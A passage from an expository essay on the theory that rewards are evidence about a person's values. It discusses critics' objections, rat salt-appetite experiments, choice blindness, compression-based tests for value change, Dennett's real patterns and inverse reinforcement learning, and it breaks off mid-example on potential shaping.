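His estimate returns to exactly 0.30 only if disvaluing the food adds nothing to the chance of disgust once the reflex is active. Suppose instead that the reflex alone causes disgust 60% of the time, and the reflex and disvaluing the food together cause it 96% of the time. His estimate should then be about 0.41. How much to discount a feeling depends on how strong the other cause is, and people presumably have only a rough idea of how strong their own reflexes are.

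The calculation also assumes that the reflex isn't one of his values, and several readers asked how he could know this. Perhaps he cares about not eating insects, and the sensible conclusion is that he likes the taste but not the larvae. He can't work out from the arithmetic which causes of reward to count as values and which as interference.

### Is it the food or the eater?

One critic denied that the man learns anything about his values when he eats. If you expect a food to be delicious and it isn't, you have learned what the food is like. If you endorsed an ideal as a teenager and find it embarrassing now, your values have changed. On this view, explaining the change doesn't require a deeper value that stayed the same.

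This is often right, but a reward usually depends on both the thing and the person. Suppose a nurse's enjoyment of a new management job is the sum of two terms, one for what the job involves and one for how much she cares about that sort of work, and she enjoys it 5 points less than she expected. If she knew little about the job (a variance of 4) and thought she knew herself fairly well (a variance of 1), then by Bayes' rule she should attribute 4 of the 5 points to the job and 1 to herself. But if she had worked alongside managers for ten years, so that her variance about the job was only 0.25, she should attribute 1 point to the job and 4 to herself, so she would have learned mostly about herself.

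It is harder to show that she discovered a value instead of acquiring one. Wentworth accepts that values sometimes change, but expects most apparent changes to be changes in people's estimates of their values. He admits that this is difficult to check, since people rarely distinguish the two when they speak. One clue might be how they reinterpret the past. A man who thinks he never valued going to church should have some other explanation of why he used to enjoy it, such as the singing, which he wouldn't need if his values had simply changed.

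### The sadist who rejects his pleasure

Another reader imagined a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts someone but doesn't endorse hurting people and avoids it. His rewards are evidence that he values cruelty, but intuitively his refusal is stronger evidence of what he values. The reader suggested that he might have two competing values, and that the wish not to hurt people is the stronger one.

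The authors replied that they meant explaining away, not a trade-off. The sadist's pleasure could come from a hardwired response or from valuing other people's pain. Once he is sure he has the hardwired response, his pleasure is much weaker evidence that he values their pain.

This reply explains why the sadist can disregard his pleasure, but not why he objects to it. In the escamoles calculation, explaining away only returned the man to his initial probability. Likewise, if the sadist initially assigned a 0.30 probability to valuing cruelty, learning about his wiring returns him to 0.30. To become confident that he opposes cruelty, he needs other evidence, such as the horror he feels afterwards. But that horror may also come from a hardwired reflex of pity. Unless he has a reason to trust the pity more than the pleasure, he can't use the theory to decide which of them to explain away.

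### Desires and values

Byrnes thinks that Wentworth's theory is about desires, not values. He suggests asking people in the street for ten everyday cases in which desires and values differ, and claims that the theory would pick out the desire in every case. For example, someone with an itchy nose wants to scratch it but wouldn't say that scratching it is one of her values. Someone who should be getting up for work stays in bed because he wants to, even though he would say that staying there doesn't accord with his values.

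In Byrnes's own account, people call something a value when they are motivated both by doing it and by the thought of themselves as someone who does it. The pillow meets only the first condition. He adds that most people would be happy for an AI to prevent their nose from itching, but someone who badly wants children wouldn't be happy for it to remove that wish.

Wentworth replied that desires are mostly about immediate rewards, while values are the more distant sources of reward. He thinks scratching an itch is a value, just a very small one. He also thinks his theory can explain why self-image matters. If a person really values something, doing it, thinking of herself doing it and seeing her friends approve should all be rewarding. When lying in bed feels good but the thought of lying in bed feels bad, the mismatch suggests that one of the signals isn't coming from her values.

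This answer is reasonable for the pillow, but it judges what a person values by whether her feelings agree, and feelings can agree for bad reasons. For example, a man in a violent gang might enjoy fighting, enjoy thinking of himself as a fighter, and have friends who admire him for it.

Byrnes also led Wentworth to tentatively give up the assumption that people act on their current estimates of their values. Byrnes argued that something in the theory has to be tied directly to what people do, and Wentworth realised that it couldn't be these estimates, since people sometimes knowingly act against their values. Dropping the assumption makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If a man can believe that he values getting up and still stay in bed, his behaviour is only indirect evidence of what he believes about his values.

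### Which hidden variable?

Suppose you enjoy a party. You might enjoy it because of the company, the music, the wine or a good night's sleep beforehand, and your brain may represent all of these. Byrnes asked Wentworth how the brain comes to treat one hidden quantity as your values and another as something that merely affects the reward signal. He also asked what would happen if the brain's model of the world contained nothing that looked like values.

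Wentworth said he was still unsure about much of this. His best guess is that evolution built in much of the structure of the part of people's world model that represents their values, so that part is less flexible than their other beliefs about the world.

Byrnes instead places the model of the world in the cortex and the learned value function in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain that receives a lot of dopamine. He says an adult may also have a mental model of her own value function, but that this model is distinct from the function, just as her mental model of her arm is distinct from her arm. On this account, people can be wrong about what motivates them even though their beliefs about it aren't what motivates them. So people's mistakes about what they want don't show that Wentworth is right. Whether Wentworth's inferred values exist remains an open question, but Wentworth regards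 his account of the brain as an empirical claim that experiments could test.

### Dopamine, sugar and hunger

The classic dopamine findings fit the evidential reading and the textbook reading about equally well. Dopamine bursts resemble the TD error δ, but an agent that treats reward as evidence can update its estimates in the same way as a TD learner, as the teacher did.

The two should differ when something else, like the teacher's cake, explains the reward. Researchers could test this by giving people the same reward with and without a believable alternative explanation, and checking whether they learn less from it when they have one. Campbell and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine fibres in mice, and the mice learned from the stimulation. This doesn't count against the theory, because the mice couldn't have known that the light was affecting their brains.

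Experiments on incentive learning look more promising. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for a sugar solution and then made them ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered nothing, so they had to rely on what they already knew. They pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again since the illness. Similarly, Balleine found that rats that had learned to press for food when they weren't hungry pressed more when hungry only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry.

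This looks very much like learning about one's own values from reward. The illness had changed how the rats would react to the sugar, but their lever-pressing didn't reflect the change until they had tasted the sugar again and found it unpleasant. The results count against any theory on which an animal's actions always reflect what it would currently enjoy. But they don't favour Wentworth and Lorell over the textbook reading, because they don't show whether the taste revealed a value the rats already had or created a new one. A learner that stores a number for each food, without representing what the number stands for, would also need to taste the food again to correct the number.

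### The salt lever

In other cases, rats don't need to taste anything. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared with a sound, a 9% salt solution was about to flow into their mouths. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and normal rats find it disgusting. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar, and another predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

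The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies act as if they were short of sodium, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. They didn't become keener on the sugar lever or the one that predicted nothing. When the salt arrived later that day, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoying it as before. Several days after their sodium had returned to normal, they had partly gone back to avoiding the salt lever, though they hadn't tasted the strong salt solution again.

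This result rules out the simplest textbook learner, because the rats revalued the lever without tasting the salt again. Suppose the lever had acquired a value of −3 and salt would now be worth +3. With a step size of 0.1, the learner's first new taste would raise the lever's value to −2.4, and the value would take seven tastes to rise above zero.

But the result doesn't support the claim that reward is the evidence, since the rats' behaviour reversed before they had received any reward from salt. Wentworth and Lorell could compare the rats to the man who hears that escamoles are healthy. The rats might already value something like keeping their sodium at the right level, and signals from their bodies could show that salt would now help. That is possible, but the rats can't have learned this from past rewards, because salt had always been unpleasant. Evolution must have supplied the connection,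 so inference from reward explains very little of the reversal.

Two other theories explain the reversal without referring to values. In Berridge's theory of incentive salience, which *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* puts in mathematical form, how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on what the animal has learned about it and on the current state of its brain and body. The second theory, homeostatic reinforcement, adds to an ordinary reinforcement learner a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state (*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*). In a simple version, reward is the decrease in the squared distance from that state. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a mouthful of salt adds 2. A rat already at 10 goes to 12, so the reward is 0 − 4 = −4. A rat at 6 goes to 8, so the reward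 is 16 − 4 = 12. If the rat can predict what salt would do to its body, the lever becomes attractive at once.

Recordings from dopamine neurons fit this well. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt normally reduced these neurons' activity below its resting level in rats, but when the rats were depleted of sodium, it produced larger peaks than the researchers had seen for sugar. So the reward signal itself depends on what the body needs.

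Hungry rats had to taste the food again and salt-deprived rats didn't, possibly because a cue that only predicts an outcome, like the salt lever, works through a different system from an action the rat performs to get something. But *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* reports that sodium depletion also makes rats work harder for salt, even when they have never been depleted before, so salt may be a special case. Either way, rats sometimes need a reward to find out what is good for them and sometimes don't, which is hard to explain with a theory that gives reward a single role.

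Incentive salience is a further problem for Wentworth's theory. The computational paper also discusses amphetamine, which can make a cue for sugar more attractive. The animal learns nothing new about sugar from the drug, so this increase in wanting doesn't look like the result of an inference. After his exchange with Byrnes, Wentworth could reply that wanting isn't the same as an estimate of value. In that case, most animal experiments don't test his theory, because they measure wanting.

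### Preferences made on the spot

People can report what they want as well as act on it, but some of their reports are easy to manipulate. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, a failure the researchers called choice blindness. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

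Choosing can also change what people like. In a typical experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Some of this is an illusion, because ratings are noisy and choices reflect preferences that the first ratings missed. Suppose people's real liking for things and the error in their ratings both have a variance of 1. If someone gives two holidays the same rating and then chooses the one she really likes more, she will later rate it about 0.8 higher than the other on average, even if her tastes haven't changed. Later studies added a comparison group that chose only after both sets of ratings, and still found some real change.

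In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) use findings like these to support a more radical view, taken from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. On this view, when someone asks people what they prefer, they construct a preference on the spot from the options in front of them rather than looking up a stored value. This would explain why different ways of measuring what something is worth to a person give different answers.

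The evidential theory can explain some of this. A person's choices are evidence of what she values, just as her rewards are. If she believes she chose a face, she has a reason to think she finds it attractive, so an experimenter who swaps the photographs is in effect giving her false evidence. The two views make different predictions about what happens if the swap makes her like the rejected face more and the experimenter then shows her the trick. If she had inferred that she liked the face, her liking should mostly return to what it was, but there is no particular reason it should if she had constructed a new preference.

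The effect of attention on preference is harder to explain in this way. Hayden and Niv cite experiments in which directing more attention to an option made people prefer it, even though its worth hadn't changed. Perhaps people mistake familiarity for liking, and so misread the evidence. But if every odd preference counts as misread evidence, no experiment could show that the theory is wrong. Hayden and Niv make the same complaint about economic value, arguing that if a value can shift with every recent event, it explains nothing beyond what the events already explain.

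### Does the brain represent value at all?

Hayden and Niv mainly argue against the idea that the brain gives each option a number on a single scale and then compares the numbers. They say people can often choose without doing this. Someone choosing a flat can pick the cheapest, or compare the flats one feature at a time and take the one that is best on the most features. People who compare options feature by feature may consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale can represent.

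There is also evidence for a common currency. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea, but describes a study in which activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money against looking at attractive faces. Causal evidence is mixed. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments as showing that the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, affect choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that switching off part of that region left choices intact.

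Hayden and Niv reply that neurons can track value without encoding it. In an early study, neurons responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better, which looks more like a preference between the options than a value on a fixed scale. They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a single scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice should together produce the same pattern as one offer of 0.10 ml. As far as they knew, no one had run this test.

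Their alternative is that the brain learns what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four actions. It always makes one of the best choices, but those strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

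Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, answer that such learners still need value in order to learn. REINFORCE is one of them. With only the immediate reward r in its update rule, it works for isolated choices but would never learn to grind the beans in Haas's coffee example. It has to use the total discounted reward that follows,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is the discount factor, and R is a sample of the action's value. The learner calculates this value, uses it to adjust its behaviour and then discards it. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that researchers should argue less about which algorithm the brain uses and more about whether animals maximise discounted reward in the first place.

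Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean the worth of a particular item, and Fox and Loewenstein use it to mean expected future reward. Neither side is discussing values in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. A person could believe that she values honesty without having a number for it in her orbitofrontal cortex. But if reward is evidence about values, a learner has to retain some information about those values from one reward to the next. If it discards its estimates and keeps only its habits, later evidence has no estimate to correct.

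One experiment that Hayden and Niv describe comes close to testing this in people. Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. Participants saw the outcomes of both options in a pair, including the one they hadn't chosen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the options in the first pair win a point 75% and 25% of the time, and those in the second lose a point 75% and 25% of the time. The worse option in the first pair is then worth 0.25 points on average, and the better option in the second is worth −0.25. When people later chose between options like these two, they tended to pick the one from the losing pair, even though it was worth less on average.

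Someone who had estimated each option's value from the rewards would have chosen the winner. The participants seem to have learned which option was better within its pair, and relied on that even when the pair no longer mattered. The worse winner was 0.25 points below the average of its pair, and the better loser was 0.25 above the average of its own. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence that people learn what to choose and not what things are worth, though they accept that models in which the brain rescales values to fit the context can explain similar effects. Either way, the mistake is a problem for the claim that people treat reward like any other evidence, since they had enough information to correct for the pairing.

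## In what sense would values inferred from reward be real?

If reward is evidence about a person's values, those values should exist in some sense. A thermometer reading is evidence about a child's core temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it. A love of teaching doesn't seem to exist in the same way, and no one expects to find it by looking inside the body. In October 2024, a month after arguing that people learn about their values from reward, Wentworth and Lorell tried to explain what people are learning about.

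### The squirgle on the screen

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* describes a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. The video was generated by a program, and no squirgle exists anywhere else. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle when it reappears, predict that its shiny spot will be there in a minute, and discover a scratch she hadn't noticed. Similarly, Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers know a lot about him and can use it to guess what he will do in the next book.

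Wentworth and Lorell think values are fictional in this sense. The rewards correspond to the screen. Both the rewards and a person's beliefs about her values physically exist, but the values themselves aren't an object in the world. A reader who asked what "values" meant was told, in a deliberately backwards definition, that values are whatever people's beliefs about their values are about.

This would be empty without a way to tell whether the beliefs are about anything. Wentworth and Lorell use compression as the test. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that describing one object and its movements takes less space than listing the colour of every pixel. Likewise, a person's values are a thing to the extent that a consistent valuation describes her rewards more briefly than a plain list. They stress that this is an empirical claim. If someone's rewards don't compress this way, a sceptic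 is right to deny that she has any values.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already defended a similar test for beliefs in *Real Patterns* (1991), which begins with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Each has ten rows in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, forming black bars, plus some random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until mentioning the bars no longer makes the description shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

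Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are only mathematical points but are very useful in physics. He contrasts these with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. So Wentworth and Lorell must define a person's values in a way that is both precise and useful for predicting her rewards.

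### Did her values change?

Wentworth and Lorell can also use the compression test to distinguish a change in someone's values from a change in her beliefs about them. If the squirgle turns into a different squirgle, the viewer needs one description for the earlier images and another for the later ones. If she notices a feathery patch that was also visible in the earlier images, one description still fits all the images, and only her beliefs have changed.

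Suppose a woman gets one reward on each of 100 weekends, we know what she did each weekend, and listing the rewards without mentioning her values takes 150 bits. Suppose also that a valuation, such as "parties are good and gardening is dull", takes 20 bits to write down and makes the rewards easier to predict, so listing them takes only 100 bits. The total is then 120 bits, which is less than 150, so by this test she has values, at least to a modest extent.

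We can also use two valuations, one for the earlier weekends and one for the later ones. The second valuation takes another 20 bits, and identifying the weekend of the change takes about 7, enough to pick out one of 128 possibilities. That makes 47 bits before we describe any rewards. If she did go off parties, two valuations should predict her rewards much better than one. The rewards might then take 40 bits, for a total of 87. This is well below the 120 bits for one valuation, so her values changed. If she didn't go off parties, the second valuation will mostly fit noise. The rewards might still take 90 bits, for a total of 137, which makes one valuation the better description. If she has nevertheless changed her mind about how much she likes parties, only her beliefs have changed.

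These code lengths also imply probabilities. Under the standard conversion, each bit saved doubles the odds, so saving 33 bits gives odds of more than eight billion to one in favour of a change. That is more confidence than 100 weekends can justify, and the odds are only as reliable as the assumption that a valuation should take 20 bits to encode.

More data could also reverse the result. In the case without a change, the second valuation saved 10 bits over 100 rewards. If that saving was noise, it won't continue. If it does continue, at a tenth of a bit per weekend, two valuations would become the shorter description after about 300 weekends. The conclusion that her values didn't change may therefore only mean that the evidence for a change is still too weak.

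Wentworth and Lorell illustrate a change in belief with a man who thinks he values power even when gaining it does some harm to others. When he gets the chance to gain power this way, he feels much more squeamish than he expected, and he concludes that he would have felt this way all along. But if he had never had the chance before, his earlier rewards contain no evidence either way, and a single constant valuation is automatically simpler than one that changed. The test would give the same result for a man who would have enjoyed it at twenty.

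### Ageing, drugs and salt

Wentworth and Lorell treat ageing and pregnancy as classic cases of changing values, since the body produces different rewards over a long period. They treat a drug rush as interference, much as a viewer would attribute half the screen suddenly turning blue to the television rather than the squirgle.

One reader objected that some people call a drug awesome and plan to take it again, without thinking that it hijacked their rewards. Similarly, someone whose allergy pill makes him drowsy may decide that he doesn't care about his work and just wants to go to bed. The reader thought that people call a feeling interference when they dislike the thought of acting on it, which has little to do with whether the signal is reliable.

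Another reader thought it more illuminating to say that the salt-deprived rats had valued a balanced body all along than to say that their values had reversed. The authors replied that the first description is right if it is the shorter of the two.

Suppose "salt is bad" and "salt is good" each take 20 bits to describe, and each switch between them takes 7. "Keep sodium near the ideal level" takes 50 bits, because it has to specify the level and how much a deviation matters. If both descriptions predict the rewards equally well, then for a rat that has run short of salt once and not yet recovered, the shorter description is that its values changed, at 47 bits. After the rat has run short and recovered three times, the two simple values and six switches take 82 bits, while the balance description still takes 50. So whether the rat's values changed would depend on how often it had been short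 of salt, even though its body works the same way in both cases. If many rats were described at once, the balance description would be shorter, but then the values would belong to the species as much as to the rat.

Ageing raises a similar problem. We could give the woman a single valuation, "parties before forty, gardens afterwards", instead of two valuations and a change between them. This takes the same 47 bits, because it is the same description in different words. If a single valuation can depend on the rat's sodium level, it isn't clear why it can't depend on the woman's age. The number of bits measures how complicated the pattern is, but we can't use it to decide whether to call the pattern a change in values.

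### Which code, and which pattern?

The results also depend on the language of the description. Suppose the language had a 2-bit word for the woman's second valuation. In the case where her values hadn't changed, a description with two valuations would then take 20 + 2 + 7 + 90 = 119 bits. That is one bit less than a description with a single valuation, so the result would reverse.

Dennett considers an extreme version of this trick, in which the sender names the pictures A to F and sends only the letter. He answers that the code must be general, and a code that could name every possible 900-dot picture would need names of up to 900 bits. The same point limits cheating about values, because giving some valuations short words leaves only longer words for the others. Mathematicians have also proved that the length of the shortest description differs between any two general-purpose programming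 languages by at most a fixed amount, however long the data are. That difference should matter little over a lifetime of rewards, but it could easily exceed the few dozen bits at stake over 100 weekends.

Even in an agreed language, the data may contain several good patterns. The philosopher of science McAllister criticised an account of scientific data for not explaining how to tell which of the many patterns in the data is evidence of a real phenomenon. Dennett thinks there is sometimes no answer. In his example, Brown and Jones both predict a woman, Ella, well, using slightly different accounts of her beliefs and desires. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones doesn't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can count this among the errors he expected to make, as Brown does when he is wrong about whether she will order steak or lobster. Their accounts may do equally well in the long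 run, and Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them describes her real beliefs.

The same could happen with values. Two valuations might describe a woman's rewards equally briefly but differ on whether she values having children. Wentworth and Lorell would then have to accept that, for now, there is no fact about whether she does. That is awkward for a theory meant to explain how people can be wrong about what they value.

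The shortest description might also leave values out. How well someone slept and when they last ate probably predict a lot about how rewarding their day will be. A fair test would include these causes first, then check whether adding a valuation shortens the description further. People also judge an option against whatever it was paired with, as in Palminteri's experiment, and accounting for this would lengthen the valuation and reduce the saving. Nobody can yet record all of a person's reward signals for years, so Wentworth and Lorell's empirical claim remains largely untested.

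### Who wrote the rewards?

One reader was surprised that the essay never uses the word "author". The reader argued that Harry Potter appears in so many books and films because J. K. Rowling invented him. Human rewards similarly come from a nervous system, which comes from genes, which come from evolution, so perhaps we should look for values there. The authors replied that the Harry Potter in Rowling's head may differ from the one in the books, and that what evolution "intended" differs much more from what it produced. They use "human values" to mean what is in the rewards.

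This deals with evolution's purposes but not with the brain. A complete model of a woman's brain would predict all of her rewards without mentioning her values. Dennett faces the same problem with beliefs, and answers that the complete model would be useless in practice. You can easily predict that a man will duck when you throw a brick at him by thinking about what he sees and wants, whereas tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and every signal from there to his muscles would be hopeless. On this view, values can be real because they are a good shortcut for prediction, even though something else underlies them.

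Byrnes pointed out that calling an idea "real" could mean three things here. The idea might correspond to something in the physical world. It might correspond to something in another world, possibly an invented one like Harry Potter's. Or it might just help a person predict what she is about to sense, including sensations from inside her own body. He thought the essay mainly argued for the third meaning, although its comparison with Harry Potter suggested the second and the word "real" suggested the first.

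The reply compared values to the temperature of an ideal gas. In the standard model, the particles' velocities follow a bell curve whose variance is proportional to the temperature T. Someone who knew every velocity could estimate T very well but not perfectly, and the gas contains nothing else to measure. With N independent velocity measurements, the remaining uncertainty is about √(2/N) of T, or 10% for 200 measurements and 1% for 20,000. But we can always imagine a world where T is a definite number, such as a computer program that stores T and uses it to generate the velocities. In this sense, every useful hidden quantity exists in some fictional world.

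If so, calling values fictional adds nothing to calling them useful. Comparing values to temperature makes them sound more real than comparing them to Harry Potter does, since most people think temperature is real, but it also sets a higher standard. Temperature predicts the readings of many kinds of instrument, as well as when water will boil. Values would be real in a similar way if the valuation that best described a woman's rewards also predicted her choices, her regrets and the advice she gave her friends.

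### Rewards that someone else chose

A different reader imagined losing all reward signals, so that nothing felt exciting or disgusting any more, and then getting a device that could restore the old signals or program new ones. The reader thought life wouldn't seem pointless in that situation, so values must depend on more than reward.

The paper compared this to a messaging app that stores its messages in a database and keeps copies in a faster but less reliable store. If the database fails, engineers can rebuild it from the copies, but the database is still normally the authoritative record of what people wrote. Similarly, a person could use her remembered estimates of her values to rebuild her rewards. A mind that had never had any rewards or values would have no reason to prefer one set to another.

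This works for someone who wants her old rewards back. But suppose she programs the device to give constant pleasure. Her rewards become a string of identical numbers, which compresses to almost nothing, and the simplest valuation that fits them is that everything is equally good. Hardly anyone would say she had discovered her values. Wentworth and Lorell can reply that the device explains the pleasure, but then they rely on facts about where the rewards came from as well as on the rewards.

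Other people affect our rewards less dramatically. One reader described a child who happens to have puritanical, hard-working friends and grows up feeling good about dutiful work, but who would have loved puzzles if his parents had been scientists. The reader also described moving to a new community and slowly adopting its politics. By the compression test, the child has come to value dutiful work instead of puzzles, and the adult may have changed his values. The reader wanted to know whether to endorse such influences, which we can't determine by comparing code lengths.

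### What else could values be?

De Font-Reaulx would describe ageing differently. On his account, basic value never changes, only people's estimates of it, so a woman who stops liking parties has learned that they contain less basic value than she thought. This fits someone who looks back and thinks the parties were never worth it, but not a new mother who cares less about her career and doesn't think she was wrong to care about it before.

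Wentworth and Lorell can also explain what would make Kurt, de Font-Reaulx's seeker of holiness, right or wrong about his values. If the shortest description of his rewards refers to singing, incense and his congregation's approval rather than holiness, he is wrong about what he values, whether or not holiness exists.

Other philosophers think that feelings are evidence of value in the world itself. In *Value, reality, and desire* (2005), Graham Oddie argues that facts about value don't depend on anyone's mind and causally affect us. In a review of the book, also titled *Value, Reality and Desire*, Chappell (2007) explains that for Oddie, to desire something is to experience it as good, much as we can experience a rose as red when we see it. On this view, desires can be wrong, as sight can be in strange lighting. They also depend on perspective, so two people can want different things without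 either of them being defective.

Chappell objects to Oddie's claim that desiring something is experiencing it as good, because Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, sees that Othello is good and hates him for it, and Milton's Satan seems to want what he experiences as evil. Chappell suggests that Oddie should claim only that this is typically true of desire. Chappell also finds Oddie's test for which concepts pick out real properties too permissive, and would rather define properties in terms of patterns, as Dennett might.

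Oddie can say that a desire is mistaken even if it fits everything else a person wants, while Wentworth and Lorell can say so only if it fits badly with her other rewards. Anyone who believes a contented sadist is making a mistake has a reason to prefer Oddie's view. But Oddie has to explain how facts about value get into the brain's reward system. In the salt experiment, the rats' need for sodium seems to explain the reversal by itself, and adding that salt had become good wouldn't improve the prediction. By Dennett's standard, facts about value that predict nothing are like the lost sock centre. A realist can reply that predicting rewards isn't the purpose of facts about value.

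Aronowitz argues that some of our values aren't in our rewards or desires. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. Masha's emotions, speech and choices are now secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still divides her days at sunset. Aronowitz thinks that part of what Masha values survives in these divisions. They also affect what she does, since asking "meat or dairy?" can lead to a different lunch from asking "spicy or not?"

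Could the divisions merely reflect values that are located elsewhere? Aronowitz accepts this for a simple program that finds its way through hedge mazes. Its designers choose the rewards, and then the map that scores best on

value of a map = expected value of the best plan made with it − cost of using it.

Anyone who knows the rewards, the mazes and the costs can work out which maps are best. People's divisions have other sources too, including their past and their language. Aronowitz cites a study in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz counts a person's divisions as part of what she values because her present rewards don't explain them and they help determine what she does.

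This argument may find values where there are none. An adult who still thinks of September as the start of the year needn't value school. Aronowitz also imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by how they affect birds. On her view, this gives Zaid a reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will find that intuitive. Her argument still bears on the choice of code. If Masha's mind has ready-made labels for meat and dairy, valuations that mention them will be shorter in her terms than in a stranger's. The right language for describing her rewards may therefore depend partly on the labels she already has.

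### Are these values good?

None of this guarantees that what a person values is good. Wentworth (2025) argues in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that the two often differ. He says people can roughly measure their values by how "yummy" things feel when imagined. His own examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. By "Goodness" he means the messages people spread about what others should value, such as sharing, not stealing and respecting one's elders. Some of these messages help people trust each other, while others seem designed to make children easier to manage.

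Wentworth advises checking which parts of Goodness are useful, dropping the rest, and paying attention to what you and other people actually value. He doesn't recommend ignoring Goodness and doing whatever feels yummy. He imagines a man called Albert who does this and ends up broke, in prison or shut out by people who used to trust him.

Readers questioned whether yumminess measures values at all. One said their considered values included helping sick friends, but they found the thought of driving over with groceries mostly annoying. The compression account can handle this better than the yumminess test, because a single feeling is only one reward. If the same person felt awful after letting a friend down and was happy to hear of a friend's recovery, a valuation that included sick friends might still best describe their rewards. Another reader brought up a 12-year-old girl who loves a style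 of clothing because older teenagers wear it. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if it feels yummy in itself, wherever she got it from, but not if she is only anxious to be liked.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, asked about a sadist who gets great pleasure from torturing animals, although everyone, including his parents, taught him it is wrong. If his values favour torture and only Goodness opposes it, he should apparently follow Goodness only when this lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth answered that the sadist might have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should torture lots of them. He thinks people resist this conclusion mostly because they want their own values to be the one true universal good.

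This claim is hard to deny with the qualifier "by their own values", since it then means little more than that people who value torture value torture. Wei Dai's objection is stronger against the advice in Wentworth's essay, because a reader who values cruelty could do terrible things to animals by following it. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier suggested that a sadist might explain his pleasure away as a hardwired response, but this doesn't help if cruelty is part of the best description of all his rewards. Wei Dai treats both felt values and Goodness as possible sources of his real values, which he expects to work out only after much more philosophy. Until then, he wants to keep his options open and avoid anything that might turn out to be an atrocity.

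A reader also objected by comparing a heroin addict whose society disapproves of heroin with a gay man whose society disapproves of gay relationships. Both yearn for something that Goodness forbids, so Wentworth's distinction seems to treat them alike. The reader thought that the addict is right when he says he doesn't want to want heroin, but that the gay man who says he doesn't want to want men is wrong about himself.

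Wentworth and Lorell could say that heroin interferes with the addict's rewards and that nothing comparable interferes with the gay man's. But in his reply to Wei Dai, Wentworth said that heroin can overwrite people's values, after which they have no particular reason, from their own point of view, to reverse the change. He seems to count a single rush as interference and a long addiction as a new set of values. The difference matters a great deal to an addict deciding whether to go into treatment, but compression may not show where one becomes the other, since "heroin is distorting his rewards" and "he now values heroin" can predict the same rewards in about the same number of bits.

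## How far can reward data determine the values behind them?

If "heroin is distorting his rewards" and "he now values heroin" fit an addict's rewards equally well, watching him for another ten years may not help us decide between them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possible answer. Noise doesn't make a quantity unidentifiable, because it averages out. The teacher with the free cake had a worse problem, since even from infinitely many afternoons she could learn only the sum of two things she wanted to know separately.

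Most of the exact results come from inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are an agent's choices rather than rewards, but similar ambiguities arise with both kinds of data.

### An agent that chooses perfectly

Suppose an observer knows what a woman would do in every situation and that she always makes the best choice by her own values. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a given pattern of behaviour optimal, and found a great many. One of them gives everything the same reward, which makes any behaviour optimal. They suggested picking the function that most sharply separates her behaviour from worse alternatives, but nothing in her behaviour shows that this function is the right one.

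Haas's coffee example shows how different the candidates can be. Call the whole beans A, the ground beans B and the finished drink C. Grinding gives the woman a reward of 0 and drinking gives her 1. Now assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for every move from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is called potential shaping. With no discounting (γ = 1), a potential of 5 for B and 0 for everything else, the rewards become

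A to B: 0 + 5 − 0 = 5,

B to C: 1 + 0 − 5 = −4.

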